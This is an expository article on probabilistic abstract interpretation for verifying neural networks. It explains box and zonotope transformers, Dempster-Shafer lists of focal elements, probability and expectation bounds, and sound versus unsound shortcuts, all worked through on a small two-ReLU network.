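# Probabilistic abstract interpretation of neural networks

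## Worst-case analysis of a neural network by abstract interpretation

Probabilistic abstract interpretation of neural networks is a family of techniques for bounding how likely a trained network is to produce a given output when its input is random. It extends abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to prove facts about every possible run of a program at once. For a neural network, the method starts with a simple geometric shape that contains all the inputs of interest and passes it through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it still contains every reachable value. The final shape contains every output that those inputs can produce. The probabilistic version attaches probabilities to the shapes and otherwise uses mostly the same techniques. A second line of work under the same name aims for the closest approximation to the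 output distribution instead of guaranteed bounds.

Testing, the usual way to check a neural network, can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many points in a region of input space. Goubault and Putot's university lecture *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* uses the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers considered replacing a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks, each turning the position and speed of an intruding aircraft into scores for five possible advisories. A regulator would want to know that the advice is "clear of conflict" in every encounter where the intruder is distant and much slower, including encounters that were never simulated.

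### Shapes in place of points

A feed-forward ReLU network is a function f from vectors to vectors, composed of layers of two kinds, with no loops. An affine layer sends x to Wx + b, where training has fixed the matrix W and the vector b. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces each coordinate t by max(0, t). Each coordinate of each intermediate vector is a neuron. Each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs 0, so a network with N of them has up to 2^N combinations of cases, and deciding exactly whether a property holds over a whole region is NP-complete. Exact solvers exist, but they can take impractically long to run. Abstract interpretation avoids this problem but is not exact.

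Write f(X) for the set of all outputs f(x) with x in X. A typical safety property then has the form f(X) ⊆ S, where S is the set of acceptable outputs. Since X is infinite, a computer needs a finite stand-in for it. An abstract element D is a shape that a few numbers describe, and its concretization γ(D) is the set of points for which it stands. An abstract transformer T for a layer f is a rule that takes the abstract element before the layer to one after it. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call T sound when, for every abstract element D,

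f(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)).

The new shape must contain everything the layer can really produce from the old one. It may contain more.

Sound transformers compose, which is why the method works on deep networks at all. Suppose T₁ is sound for the layer f₁ and T₂ for the next layer f₂. Soundness of T₁ gives f₁(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T₁(D)). Applying f₂ to both sides preserves the inclusion, because a function sends a smaller set into the image of a larger one, so

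f₂(f₁(γ(D))) ⊆ f₂(γ(T₁(D))) ⊆ γ(T₂(T₁(D))),

where the last step is the soundness of T₂ at the element T₁(D). The same argument extends to any number of layers. An analyst therefore needs one sound rule for each type of layer and no separate proof for each network.

If the final shape lies inside S, the property holds for every input in the starting shape. If the shape extends outside S, the analysis is inconclusive, because the network may actually violate the property or the excess may come from the enlargements along the way. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, warns that proofs about real-valued variables may fail for the rounded arithmetic computers use. He raises this point about exact solvers, but it applies equally to shapes unless the implementation rounds every bound outwards.

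### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest abstract element is a box, which gives each neuron an interval [l, h]. For an affine combination w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the new lower bound is b plus the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢhᵢ), and the new upper bound is b plus the sum over i of max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢhᵢ). A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds gives the new interval [max(0, l), max(0, h)].

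Boxes do not record relations between neurons. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a network that computes x + (−x), which is always zero. For x in [0, 1], the two terms have the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and the box rule for their sum gives [−1, 1]. This result is far too wide, even though each step used the tightest possible interval. Composing the best transformers for each layer therefore does not in general give the best transformer for the network.

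A zonotope repairs part of this. It is the image of a cube under an affine map, which is the set of points c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₚgₚ, where c is the centre, the vectors gⱼ are the generators, and each coefficient εⱼ ranges over [−1, 1]. Each neuron is expressed in the same ε's, so the zonotope records how neurons vary together. In x + (−x), for example, the terms cancel and the result is exactly zero. The interval of a single neuron is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. An affine layer maps c to Wc + b and each gⱼ to Wgⱼ, with no loss of precision.

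The ReLU takes more work. Let x be the neuron's input, with range [l, h], and y its output. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU changes nothing and the expression passes through unaltered; if h ≤ 0 the output is zero. Both cases are exact. When l < 0 < h, the graph of the ReLU has a kink at zero and no zonotope fits it exactly. The usual remedy is to enclose the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of a common slope λ. Albarghouthi takes the lower side to be y = λx and the upper side to be y = λx + h(1 − λ), which passes through the point (h, h). The upper side must also stay at or above zero at x = l, and this requires λ ≤ h/(h − l). The parallelogram has width h − l and height h(1 − λ), so its area shrinks as λ grows, and the best admissible choice is

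λ = h/(h − l).

A slope steeper than this would need a taller parallelogram again. (Most papers call the upper end u and write the slope as u/(u − l); the letter h avoids a clash with a neuron named u in the example below.) The output expression is λ times the input expression, plus η, plus η times a new coefficient ε that appears nowhere else, with

η = h(1 − λ)/2 = −lh/(2(h − l)).

The new generator represents the uncertainty about where the true value lies between the two sloping sides. Each ReLU whose input range includes both negative and positive values adds one such generator, so the description grows with depth.

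Choosing the parallelogram with the smallest area is a heuristic. Goubault and Putot point out that different slopes give parallelograms that do not contain one another, and that the box is one of these candidates, with slope zero. Singh and colleagues explain that no best zonotope rule exists for this case, because the best answer would be the intersection of all sound answers, and an intersection of zonotopes need not be a zonotope. The minimal-area parallelogram also includes negative outputs on the left, although a ReLU never produces them.

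### Both passes on a small network

Goubault and Putot use a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1]. The first affine layer computes u = x1 − x2 and v = x1 + x2, a ReLU acts on each, and the last layer computes

z1 = ReLU(u) − ReLU(v), z2 = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v).

With boxes, u and v both get the interval [−3, 3]. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 3], and the last layer gives z1 in [−3, 3] and z2 in [0, 6]. Most of the over-approximation enters at the first step, where the reachable pairs (u, v) fill a tilted rectangle of area 16 but the box around it has area 36. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda use this layer in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* to illustrate the wrapping effect.

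With zonotopes, write x1 = 2ε₁ and x2 = ε₂. Then u = 2ε₁ − ε₂ and v = 2ε₁ + ε₂, which describes the tilted rectangle exactly. Both neurons range over [−3, 3], so λ = 3/6 = 0.5 and η = 0.75, and the ReLU rule gives

ReLU(u): 0.75 + ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃
ReLU(v): 0.75 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₄.

Subtracting cancels the ε₁ terms and leaves z1 = −ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄, which lies in [−2.5, 2.5]. Adding cancels the ε₂ terms and leaves z2 = 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.75ε₃ + 0.75ε₄, which lies in [−2, 5].

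The network has only two ReLUs, so we can also compute the exact answer. The input rectangle has area 8 and divides into four pieces, one for each on/off combination of the ReLUs. The outputs are linear on each piece.

| ReLUs switched on | Piece of the input rectangle | Area | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 3 | −2·x2 | 2·x1 |
| neither | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| only u | x2 < 0, \|x1\| < −x2 | 1 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
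| only v | x2 > 0, \|x1\| < x2 | 1 | −(x1 + x2) | x1 + x2 |

On the first piece z1 covers [−2, 2] and z2 covers [0, 4], and the other pieces add nothing beyond that.

| Output | Boxes | Zonotopes | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [−3, 3] | [−2.5, 2.5] | [−2, 2] |
| z2 | [0, 6] | [−2, 5] | [0, 4] |

Zonotopes give the tighter range for z1. For z2, neither range contains the other, because the parallelogram extends below zero and this loosens the zonotope's lower bound. Both ranges are sound, so their intersection is also sound, and it gives z2 in [0, 5]. Splitting the input rectangle and analysing each piece separately can tighten the ranges further.

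How much a zonotope improves on boxes depends on the input region and on the question being asked. Around the point (1, 0), with a perturbation of at most 0.3 in each input, u and v both stay positive, so no ReLU has an input range that straddles zero. The zonotope then gives the exact ranges, [−0.6, 0.6] for z1 and [1.4, 2.6] for z2, while boxes give [−1.2, 1.2] and [0.8, 3.2].

In a worked example by Singh and colleagues, the choice of which quantity to bound matters more than the choice of shape. The aim is to prove that one output o0 of a slightly different network always exceeds another, o1. Boxes give o0 in [0.6, 2.3] and o1 in [−1.3, 1.6], which overlap, so the proof fails. The separate zonotope ranges overlap too, but the zonotope expression for o0 − o1 has a lower bound of about 0.12, which proves the claim. Boxes can prove it too if they are applied to the difference. The published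 expressions imply that o0 − o1 equals 1.5 − a + 2b, where a and b are the two ReLU outputs. Boxes put a in [0.1, 1.3] and b in [0, 0.5], which gives the difference a lower bound of 0.2.

### From ranges to probabilities

Suppose that outputs with z2 ≥ 2 are undesirable in the small network. The box range [0, 6], the zonotope range [−2, 5] and the exact range [0, 4] all contain values on either side of 2, so a worst-case analysis cannot rule out z2 ≥ 2, however precise its shapes. It cannot rule out z1 ≤ −2 either, because z1 does reach −2. The two events differ greatly in how often they happen, but expressing that difference requires a distribution on the inputs.

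A distribution assigns each set of possible values a probability between 0 and 1, so that the whole space gets 1 and the probabilities of disjoint sets add up. The cumulative distribution function of a random number X is F(t) = P(X ≤ t), the probability that X is at most t. If X is a random input to a network f, the pushforward is the distribution of the output f(X). It gives a set B of outputs the probability that X falls among the inputs that f sends into B:

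P(f(X) ∈ B) = P(X ∈ f⁻¹(B)).

Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on their intervals. Then the probability of any region of inputs is its area divided by 8, and the table of pieces is enough to answer both questions.

We first compute the probability that z2 ≥ 2. Where both ReLUs are on, z2 = 2·x1, so the condition is x1 ≥ 1. This gives the rectangle with x1 in [1, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1], which has area 2 and lies entirely in the region where both ReLUs are on. Where only one ReLU is on, z2 stays below 2. The probability is therefore 2/8 = 1/4.

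For z1 ≤ −2, the piece with both ReLUs on requires −2·x2 ≤ −2, so x2 = 1, with x1 anywhere from 1 to 2. No other piece reaches −2. The event therefore occurs only on a line segment at the edge of the input rectangle, and its probability is 0 because a segment has no area. These values agree with the finest guaranteed bounds computed by Goubault and colleagues, which are 0.25 to 0.251 for the first event and 0 to 0.000003 for the second.

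The whole pushforward of z2 is available in the same way. Fix x2 and let s = |x2|. As x1 grows, z2 never decreases, and for t ≥ 0 the condition z2 ≤ t means x1 ≤ t/2 when s ≤ t/2 and x1 ≤ t − s otherwise. Adding up the lengths of these intervals over all x2 and dividing by 8 gives

F(t) = (12 + 8t − t²)/32 for 0 ≤ t ≤ 2,
F(t) = (t + 4)/8 for 2 ≤ t ≤ 4,

with F(t) = 0 below zero and 1 above four. At t = 2 both formulas give 3/4, which matches the 1/4 above. At t = 0 the function jumps from 0 to 3/8: the input distribution gives no single point any probability, but the ReLUs flatten a piece of area 3 onto the one value z2 = 0.

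## Attaching probability mass to abstract elements

We could write down the whole distribution of z2 because the small network has only four linear pieces. A network with hundreds of ReLUs can have too many pieces to do this, so the analysis needs a finite way to represent a distribution. The usual choice is a list of abstract elements S₁, …, Sₖ with non-negative masses w₁, …, wₖ that sum to 1. We call an element with nonzero mass a focal element, and the whole list a Dempster-Shafer structure.

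### The distributions a list stands for

To keep the notation light, let Sᵢ also denote the set of points γ(Sᵢ). The concretization of the list is the set of all distributions of the form

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ,

where each μᵢ can be any distribution that puts all its probability inside Sᵢ. Adje, Bouissou and colleagues, in *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs* (2013), describe this as a draw in two steps. First pick a focal element at random, with the masses as probabilities, and then pick a value inside it in any way at all.

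The second step does not specify how the mass is distributed within each element. A mass of 0.5 on [0, 1] could be spread uniformly, concentrated at 0.3, or split equally between the endpoints. An analyst who assumes it is uniform has added an assumption, and conclusions that depend on it may be false.

Focal elements may also overlap, so an element's mass is generally not the probability that the value lies in it. Suppose a list for a number y gives [0, 1] mass 0.5, [0.5, 2] mass 0.3 and [1.5, 3] mass 0.2. The probability that y lies in [0.5, 2] is at least 0.3, but it can be as high as 1, because all the mass of [0, 1] may lie above 0.5 and all the mass of [1.5, 3] below 2. Overlaps are hard to avoid, since a network can map two separate input regions to overlapping output sets.

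### Bounds on a probability

Let B be an event, such as y > 1. Under any distribution in the set, its probability is

P(B) = w₁μ₁(B) + … + wₖμₖ(B).

If Sᵢ lies inside B, then μᵢ(B) = 1. If Sᵢ and B have no point in common, then μᵢ(B) = 0. In the remaining case μᵢ(B) can be anything from 0 to 1, since μᵢ may put everything on a point of Sᵢ outside B or on a point inside it. Hence

(sum of wᵢ over all Sᵢ ⊆ B) ≤ P(B) ≤ (sum of wᵢ over all Sᵢ that meet B).

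The left side is the lower probability of B and the right side is the upper probability, often called belief and plausibility. Each side equals the probability of B under some distribution in the set, so the list alone can't give tighter bounds. Their difference is the undecided mass, which belongs to the elements that intersect B without lying inside it.

| Focal element | Mass | Position relative to y > 1 | Share of lower probability | Share of upper probability |
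|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | outside | 0 | 0 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.3 | partly inside | 0 | 0.3 |
| [1.5, 3] | 0.2 | inside | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

So y exceeds 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the undecided mass is 0.3. If the event is y ≥ 1 instead, the upper probability rises from 0.5 to 1, because [0, 1] contains the point 1 and all of the interval's mass might lie there.

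The complementary event y ≤ 1 has lower probability 0.5 and upper probability 0.8. An event's lower probability is always 1 minus the upper probability of its complement. The lower probabilities of y > 1 and y ≤ 1 add up to only 0.7 because the remaining 0.3 is attached to [0.5, 2], which lies inside neither event.

### Bounds on an expectation

The same argument works for averages. Let h be a bounded real-valued function of the output. Its average under μᵢ cannot be less than its smallest value on Sᵢ or more than its largest, so

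Σ wᵢ · inf h(Sᵢ) ≤ E[h(Y)] ≤ Σ wᵢ · sup h(Sᵢ),

where inf and sup stand for the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of the values of h on Sᵢ. If h is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, these are the lower and upper probabilities again. For the mean of y, the lower bound is 0.5·0 + 0.3·0.5 + 0.2·1.5 = 0.45 and the upper bound is 0.5·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·3 = 1.7. Adje and colleagues define the meaning of a program through expectation bounds for all such functions h, because bounds on the probabilities of events alone do not let them define what happens when one program step follows another.

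In the small network, z2 is exactly 0 when neither ReLU is on, so the point 0 gets mass 3/8. When both are on, z2 lies in [0, 4], with mass 3/8. In the two remaining pieces, which have total mass 1/4, z2 lies between 0 and 2. Only [0, 4] contains values above 2, so the probability that z2 > 2 lies between 0 and 3/8; the exact value is 1/4. The mean of z2 lies between 0 and 4·3/8 + 2·1/4 = 2, and integrating over the pieces gives its exact value, 13/12. Both ranges are loose, but their upper bounds improve on worst-case analysis.

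### One element, or many points

Suppose the list has a single element with mass 1. Then P(B) is 1 if the element lies inside B, 0 if it does not overlap B, and anywhere from 0 to 1 otherwise. This is worst-case analysis expressed as probabilities. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) point out in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* that this analysis can prove that a probability lies between l and u only when l = 0 or u = 1, so it cannot establish a range such as 0.6 to 0.8.

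If every focal element is a single point, the second step of the draw leaves no choice. The list then represents one discrete distribution, and the lower and upper probabilities of every event are equal. Most useful lists fall between these extremes. Smaller elements usually leave less mass undecided, but it takes more of them to cover a continuous distribution.

Mirman and colleagues believe they were the first to apply probabilistic abstract interpretation to neural networks. In their toy example, the input is a random point on a broken line, which a ReLU layer turns into six line segments. They replace five of the segments with one box of mass 0.6, which represents every way of distributing that mass within the box. After the last layer, the whole box lies where the classifier outputs class 1, while the remaining segment, with mass 0.4, crosses the decision boundary. The probability of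 class 1 therefore has a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1. Keeping all six segments would have given the same lower bound but required more computation.

### Monniaux's analysis of probabilistic programs

Monniaux proposed this construction in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics* in 2000, two decades before it was used on networks. He designed it for programs that call random number generators or read random inputs. One of his motivating cases is the program that controls a copying machine. The machine's sensors sometimes fail, and the manufacturer wants an upper bound on the probability that enough of them fail together to mislead the program.

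Monniaux first considers disjoint sets, each with an upper bound on its probability. This representation is easy to picture but hard to compute with, because a program can map disjoint sets onto overlapping ones. He therefore represents a distribution as a sum of parts, where each part lies within one abstract element and the elements may overlap. In the simplest version, each element has only an upper bound on the probability mass of its part. The bounds need not sum to 1, and in one of his figures they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

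Upper bounds on weight suit the if-statements of ordinary programs. An assignment moves each element without changing its weight. A test such as y ≤ 6 − x cuts each element down to the part that passes. Because the distribution of weight inside the element is unknown, that part may hold all, some or none of the weight, so the old weight remains a sound upper bound. The analysis therefore yields only upper bounds on probabilities. Subtracting an upper bound on the complement from 1 does not give a valid lower bound, because programs may fail to terminate and the total weight at the end can then be less than 1.

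Monniaux tested the method on a program that adds four independent random numbers, each uniform on [−1, 1]. He cut [−1, 1] into ten intervals of mass 0.1. Adding four intervals of width 0.2 gives an interval of width 0.8, so a focal element of the result can be four times as wide as the initial intervals. For segments of length 0.2, the upper bounds on probability were far above the exact values, because many wide elements overlap each short segment and all their mass might lie there. Monniaux explains that the masses stay almost exact but their locations become less precise. The bounds were much tighter for segments of length 1, and also when he cut [−1, 1] into 100 intervals.

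The lists can also become long. Combining independent draws multiplies the lengths of their lists, so four draws with ten intervals each produce 10,000 combinations. Many combinations sum to the same interval, and merging them by adding their masses loses no information. In this example, merging would leave 37 intervals.

A year later Monniaux, in *Backwards Abstract Interpretation of Probabilistic Programs*, ran the analysis in the other direction. It starts from an output event and computes a weight function g on the inputs, where g(x) is the probability that the event occurs if the program starts from x. If the input is random with distribution μ, the probability of the event is the integral of g with respect to μ. One of his programs adds to x the average of two independent draws from [−1, 1] and then tests whether |x| ≤ 1. For this test, g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 1/2. At x = 2 the test succeeds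 only if both draws equal −1, which is possible but has probability 0, so g(2) = 0. The analysis bounds g from above by a sum of weights attached to regions of inputs, from which the analyst can also see which inputs are most likely to cause the event.

Monniaux's *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, from the same period, gives a guarantee that holds only with statistical confidence. The method samples the random inputs, covers the other inputs with worst-case analysis, and counts the trials in which the analysis cannot exclude the event. With n trials, the observed frequency plus a margin t is a valid upper bound on the event's probability, except with probability at most e^(−2nt²). A margin of 0.01 and a failure probability of 1% require about 23,000 trials. The method suits programs with many random inputs, but rare events need a great many samples.

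### Cousot and Monerau: random scenarios and ordinary behaviour

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Monerau, 2012) presents a more general framework that separates a program's random choices from the rest of its semantics. A scenario ω fixes the outcome of every random choice before the program starts, so the program has an ordinary non-random meaning S(ω), which may be a final state or a set of possible runs. The program's probabilistic meaning is the function S together with a probability distribution μ on the scenarios. The pushforward of μ under S gives the probability of each property.

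One of their example programs has four scenarios. It sets x to 0 with probability 2/3 and to 1 otherwise. If x = 0, it sets y to 2 with probability 1/4 and to 4 otherwise. If x = 1, it sets y to 1 with probability 1/5 and to 3 otherwise.

| Scenario | Probability | Final x | Final y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6 | 0 | 2 |
| ω₂ | 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| ω₃ | 1/3 · 1/5 = 1/15 | 1 | 1 |
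| ω₄ | 1/3 · 4/5 = 4/15 | 1 | 3 |

Cousot and Monerau simplify this object in three ways, which an analyst can combine. One is to replace the exact result in each scenario with an abstract element from an existing analysis. For example, an analysis that tracks the value of x and the parity of y gives "x = 0, y even" in ω₁ and ω₂, and "x = 1, y odd" in ω₃ and ω₄.

Another option is to merge scenarios, adding their probabilities and joining their results. If we merge the scenarios that share a value of x and describe y by an interval, we get x = 0 with y in [2, 4] at mass 2/3, and x = 1 with y in [1, 3] at mass 1/3. This list of focal elements bounds the probability of y ≥ 2 between 2/3 and 1, and the exact value is 14/15. Merging all four scenarios leaves one element, x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 4], with mass 1, as in the classical analysis. We can also merge selectively. In the slides *An abstract-interpretation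 based framework for verification and static analysis of probabilistic programs*, Monerau and Cousot discard only the random choice of x in a similar program whose test does not depend on x, and keep the probabilities for y.

The remaining simplification discards which scenario produced which result and keeps only the distribution over abstract elements. In the parity analysis, "x = 0, y even" has mass 2/3 and "x = 1, y odd" has mass 1/3. Cousot and Monerau compute the probability of a property by adding the masses of all elements that imply it. This sum is the lower probability described above, and for "y even" it is 2/3. They count one distribution as more precise than another if it gives every property at least as high a lower probability. They also warn that an analysis may give [0, 10] more probability than [0, 5] and [5, 10] together. This happens when some mass belongs to a focal element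 such as [4, 6], which lies inside neither half.

Keeping the probability masses separate from the abstract elements makes it easy to reuse existing analyses. A statement that makes no random choice acts the same way in every scenario, so the analysis can apply the statement's classical rule to the abstract elements and leave the masses unchanged. Random statements need new rules, which somebody has to design and prove sound by hand. A trained network with fixed weights has no random statements, so the only randomness is in its input.

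Cousot and Monerau leave implementation and experiments to future work, so their paper offers little evidence about performance. They conjecture in their slides that their framework can express other methods, including Monniaux's analysis. *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* (2020) addresses the practical side of the idea and reuses existing non-probabilistic analyses to derive both upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of output events.

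### When the input distribution is only partly known

So far, the set of distributions has arisen only from approximation, with the list enclosing one true distribution. Adje and colleagues argue that the input itself often has to be described by a set. Their example is a digital camera whose pixels carry Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the temperature, and the software has to work anywhere between −20 and 40 degrees Celsius, so no single distribution describes the noise in all of these conditions. Treating the noise as an arbitrary value in some range would be sound, but would discard what the engineers know about it.

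The running example is a numerical filter, a loop that combines recent sensor readings with its own earlier outputs. Each reading is uniform on [−A, A], where A is an unknown number between 0 and 0.2 that may change from one reading to the next. We can build a small list for one reading X by writing X = A·U, with U uniform on [−1, 1], and cutting the range of U into quarters. If U lies between −1 and −0.5, then X lies in [−0.2, 0]. If U lies between −0.5 and 0, then X lies in [−0.1, 0]. The positive side mirrors this, so the intervals [−0.2, 0], [−0.1, 0], [0, 0.1] and [0, 0.2] each get mass 1/4. They overlap because A is unknown. The list bounds the probability that X > 0.1 between 0 and 1/4. The probability reaches the lower bound whenever A ≤ 0.1 and the upper bound when A = 0.2.

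The worst value of A depends on the question, so an analysis used for several questions must keep the whole set of values rather than one pessimistic choice. For example, A = 0.2 maximizes the probability that X > 0.1, but it also minimizes the probability that |X| ≤ 0.05, which is then 1/4. For A ≤ 0.05, the second event is certain.

Adje and colleagues also object to Cousot and Monerau's scenario approach. As they describe it, a scenario is an infinite sequence of coin flips, so the analyst has to supply a program that turns coin flips into, for example, a Gaussian number, and the analyser has to reason precisely about that program. This objection is fair for an implementation built that way, but the 2012 definition allows any probability space as the scenario space.

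Describing a partly known input with shapes and masses loses some information. The four intervals above admit every uniform distribution on [−A, A], but also many other distributions. Adje and colleagues met this problem when they computed bounds on the cumulative distribution function of the filter's output after 100 steps. The bounds were much wider than the spread in simulations with uniform inputs. When they simulated non-uniform inputs close to the edges of the admitted set, the results came much nearer to the bounds, which were then about twice as far apart as the simulated results.

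## What a layer's transformer must preserve

A list of focal elements describes a distribution at one point in the network, and the analysis has to carry that description through every layer. Write f#μ for the pushforward of a distribution μ through a layer f, and γ(A) for the set of distributions that a list A stands for. An abstract transformer T is sound for f when

f#μ ∈ γ(T(A)) for every list A and every μ in γ(A).

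If a distribution is possible before the layer, its pushforward must be possible after it. The new list may also admit other distributions. The condition covers every μ in γ(A) because the analysis has only the list, which does not identify the true distribution. Mirman and colleagues impose this condition on each layer separately.

### Why the condition composes and bare probabilities do not

The proof follows the one for sets of points. For layers f₁ and f₂ and any event B, f₂(f₁(X)) lies in B exactly when f₁(X) lies in f₂⁻¹(B). Pushing μ through f₁ and the result through f₂ therefore gives the pushforward of μ through the two layers together. Let T₁ be sound for f₁ and T₂ for f₂, and take any μ in γ(A). Soundness of T₁ gives f₁#μ ∈ γ(T₁(A)). Soundness of T₂, applied to the list T₁(A) and the distribution f₁#μ, gives

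f₂#(f₁#μ) ∈ γ(T₂(T₁(A))).

The step repeats for any number of layers. If the first list admits the true input distribution, the last list admits the true output distribution, and its lower and upper probabilities bound the true probability of every output event.

Plain statements about probabilities do not chain in this way. Let X be uniform on [−1, 1] and let Y = max(0, X). Then Y lies in [0, 1] with probability 1, and it exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/4, since it does so exactly when X does. Combining the fact that Y lies in [0, 1] with the fact that a uniform number on [0, 1] exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/2 would give the wrong answer, 1/2, because Y is not uniform on [0, 1]. The ReLU has moved half of the probability onto the single point 0.

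Requiring a statement that holds for every distribution on [0, 1] is too strong a fix. The distributions on a set include those that put all their probability on one point, and a fixed point either lands in the target event or misses it. If a positive lower bound holds for every distribution on the set, then every point of the set lands in the event, and the probability is always 1. So a claim such as "the probability of D is at least p" combines only with a worst-case claim about what the later layers do to D.

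Mirman and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the claim with the set of all distributions that satisfy it. As a list of focal elements, "the probability of D is at least p" puts mass p on D and mass 1 − p on the whole space. The next layer can propagate this list soundly, like any other, but the list contains very little information. It doesn't specify where in D the mass p lies, and the remaining 1 − p can be anywhere. A longer list with smaller elements keeps more of what the analyst knew at the input.

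### Rules for moving and merging mass

Existing transformers for boxes and zonotopes already do most of the work. Suppose a list has elements Sᵢ with masses wᵢ, and an ordinary sound transformer encloses each image f(Sᵢ) in a new shape Sᵢ′. Then the shapes Sᵢ′ with the same masses wᵢ form a sound list. To see this, take any distribution μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ that the old list admits. The pushforward of a mixture is the mixture of the pushforwards, so

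f#μ = Σ wᵢ(f#μᵢ),

and each f#μᵢ has all its probability in f(Sᵢ), which lies in Sᵢ′. The argument never uses how the mass is spread inside Sᵢ.

The analysis relies on the containment f(Sᵢ) ⊆ Sᵢ′, which a shortcut in the implementation can break. In the small network, x1 lies in [−2, 2], x2 lies in [−1, 1] and u = x1 − x2. The correct box rule gives u in [−3, 3], but an implementation that maps only the lowest corner (−2, −1) and the highest corner (2, 1) of the input box would give [−1, 1]. It would then report probability 0 for u > 1, although the true probability with uniform inputs is 1/4.

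A layer's transformer must also keep the sum of the masses at 1. Unlike some of the programs Monniaux studied, a feed-forward network always produces an output, so no mass is lost. Deleting elements with tiny masses saves memory, and lower probabilities computed from the remaining elements are still valid, but an upper probability can then be too low by as much as the deleted mass. Rescaling the remaining masses to sum to 1 can make the lower probabilities wrong too.

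The earlier list for y has mass 0.5 on [0, 1], 0.3 on [0.5, 2] and 0.2 on [1.5, 3]. If we delete the last element and rescale, the other two masses become 0.625 and 0.375. Under the new list, the probability of y ≤ 1 is at least 0.625, but under the original list it can be as low as 0.5.

Merging shortens a list soundly. Two elements Sᵢ and Sⱼ can give way to any shape S that contains both, with mass wᵢ + wⱼ. If μᵢ and μⱼ are the distributions inside the old elements, then

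wᵢμᵢ + wⱼμⱼ = (wᵢ + wⱼ)ν, where ν = (wᵢμᵢ + wⱼμⱼ)/(wᵢ + wⱼ),

and ν has all its probability inside S. The new list admits everything the old one did and usually more, so merging can widen the bounds but never makes them false.

Suppose the analysis cuts a focal element S, with mass w, into two disjoint parts S′ and S″. If the distribution ν inside S is known, S′ gets mass w·ν(S′) and S″ gets w·ν(S″), and each part keeps ν restricted to it. If ν is unknown, no division of the mass is safe, because all of it might lie in either part. The analysis can still push the two parts through the layer separately and treat the union of the results as one focal element with mass w. This element counts towards the lower probability of an event B only if both results lie inside B.

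### Independence and volume as false shortcuts

In the small network, the first layer computes u = x1 − x2 and v = x1 + x2 from independent uniform inputs. Each of u and v is positive with probability 1/2, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 that both are positive. The true probability is 3/8, because both ReLUs are on in a region of area 3 out of a total area of 8. The error arises because u and v both increase with x1, which makes them dependent even though the inputs are independent.

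In terms of lists, the mistake is to describe u by two intervals, u ≤ 0 and u > 0, with mass 1/2 each, do the same for v, and then multiply the masses. The product list has four boxes with mass 1/4 each, and each box fixes the signs of u and v. The true probabilities are 3/8 for both positive, 3/8 for neither positive, and 1/8 for each of the other two combinations, so the product list does not admit the true distribution. The error is not conservative, because the product list underestimates the probability that both are positive (1/4 instead of 3/8) and overestimates the probability that exactly one is (1/2 instead of 1/4). Methods for lists whose dependence is unknown must allow for every way of pairing the values.

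Splitting mass in proportion to volume gives the same wrong number. Suppose the analysis keeps one box for the pair, [−3, 3] × [−3, 3], with mass 1. The ReLUs act differently on the four quadrants, so the analysis cuts the box along the axes and gives each quadrant its share of the area, 1/4. This assumes that (u, v) is uniform on the box, but the pair fills a tilted rectangle inside it. Assuming uniformity can also fail for a single neuron. The part of [−3, 3] above 1 is a third of the interval, but u exceeds 1 with probability only 1/4.

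A sound transformer keeps the box whole. The ReLUs map the box to [0, 3] × [0, 3] with mass 1, which bounds the probability of "both positive" between 0 and 1, a correct but uninformative result. The analyst knows the distribution at the input, so cutting the input box and dividing its mass is sound, and doing so reduces the undecided mass later.

### Atoms at zero

The jump in the distribution function of z2 is typical of ReLU networks. If a neuron's input has cumulative distribution function F, its output's distribution function is 0 for t < 0 and F(t) for t ≥ 0. This function jumps by F(0) at t = 0, so the output is exactly 0 with probability F(0). A single point with positive probability is called an atom.

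With several neurons, probability also collects on lower-dimensional sets. After the ReLUs of the small network, the pair (ReLU(u), ReLU(v)) is at the origin with probability 3/8 and on each of the two axes, away from the origin, with probability 1/8. The remaining 3/8 is spread over an area. No density function can describe this whole distribution. It now also matters whether an inequality is strict, because z2 ≥ 0 has probability 1 and z2 > 0 has probability 5/8.

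Focal elements can represent atoms easily. The point 0 is a box with equal endpoints, and any box that contains 0 allows distributions with an atom there. Singh and colleagues list other work that gives each box upper and lower bounds on the probability density. Such an analysis needs an extra mechanism for ReLU outputs, because no finite density gives a single point positive probability.

Affine layers can flatten a distribution too. A layer with two inputs and three outputs maps a rectangle to a flat patch with zero volume in three-dimensional space. In a decoder that turns a few dozen numbers into an image, the reachable values also have zero volume in the surrounding space, so a share of volume is an especially poor guide to where the probability lies.

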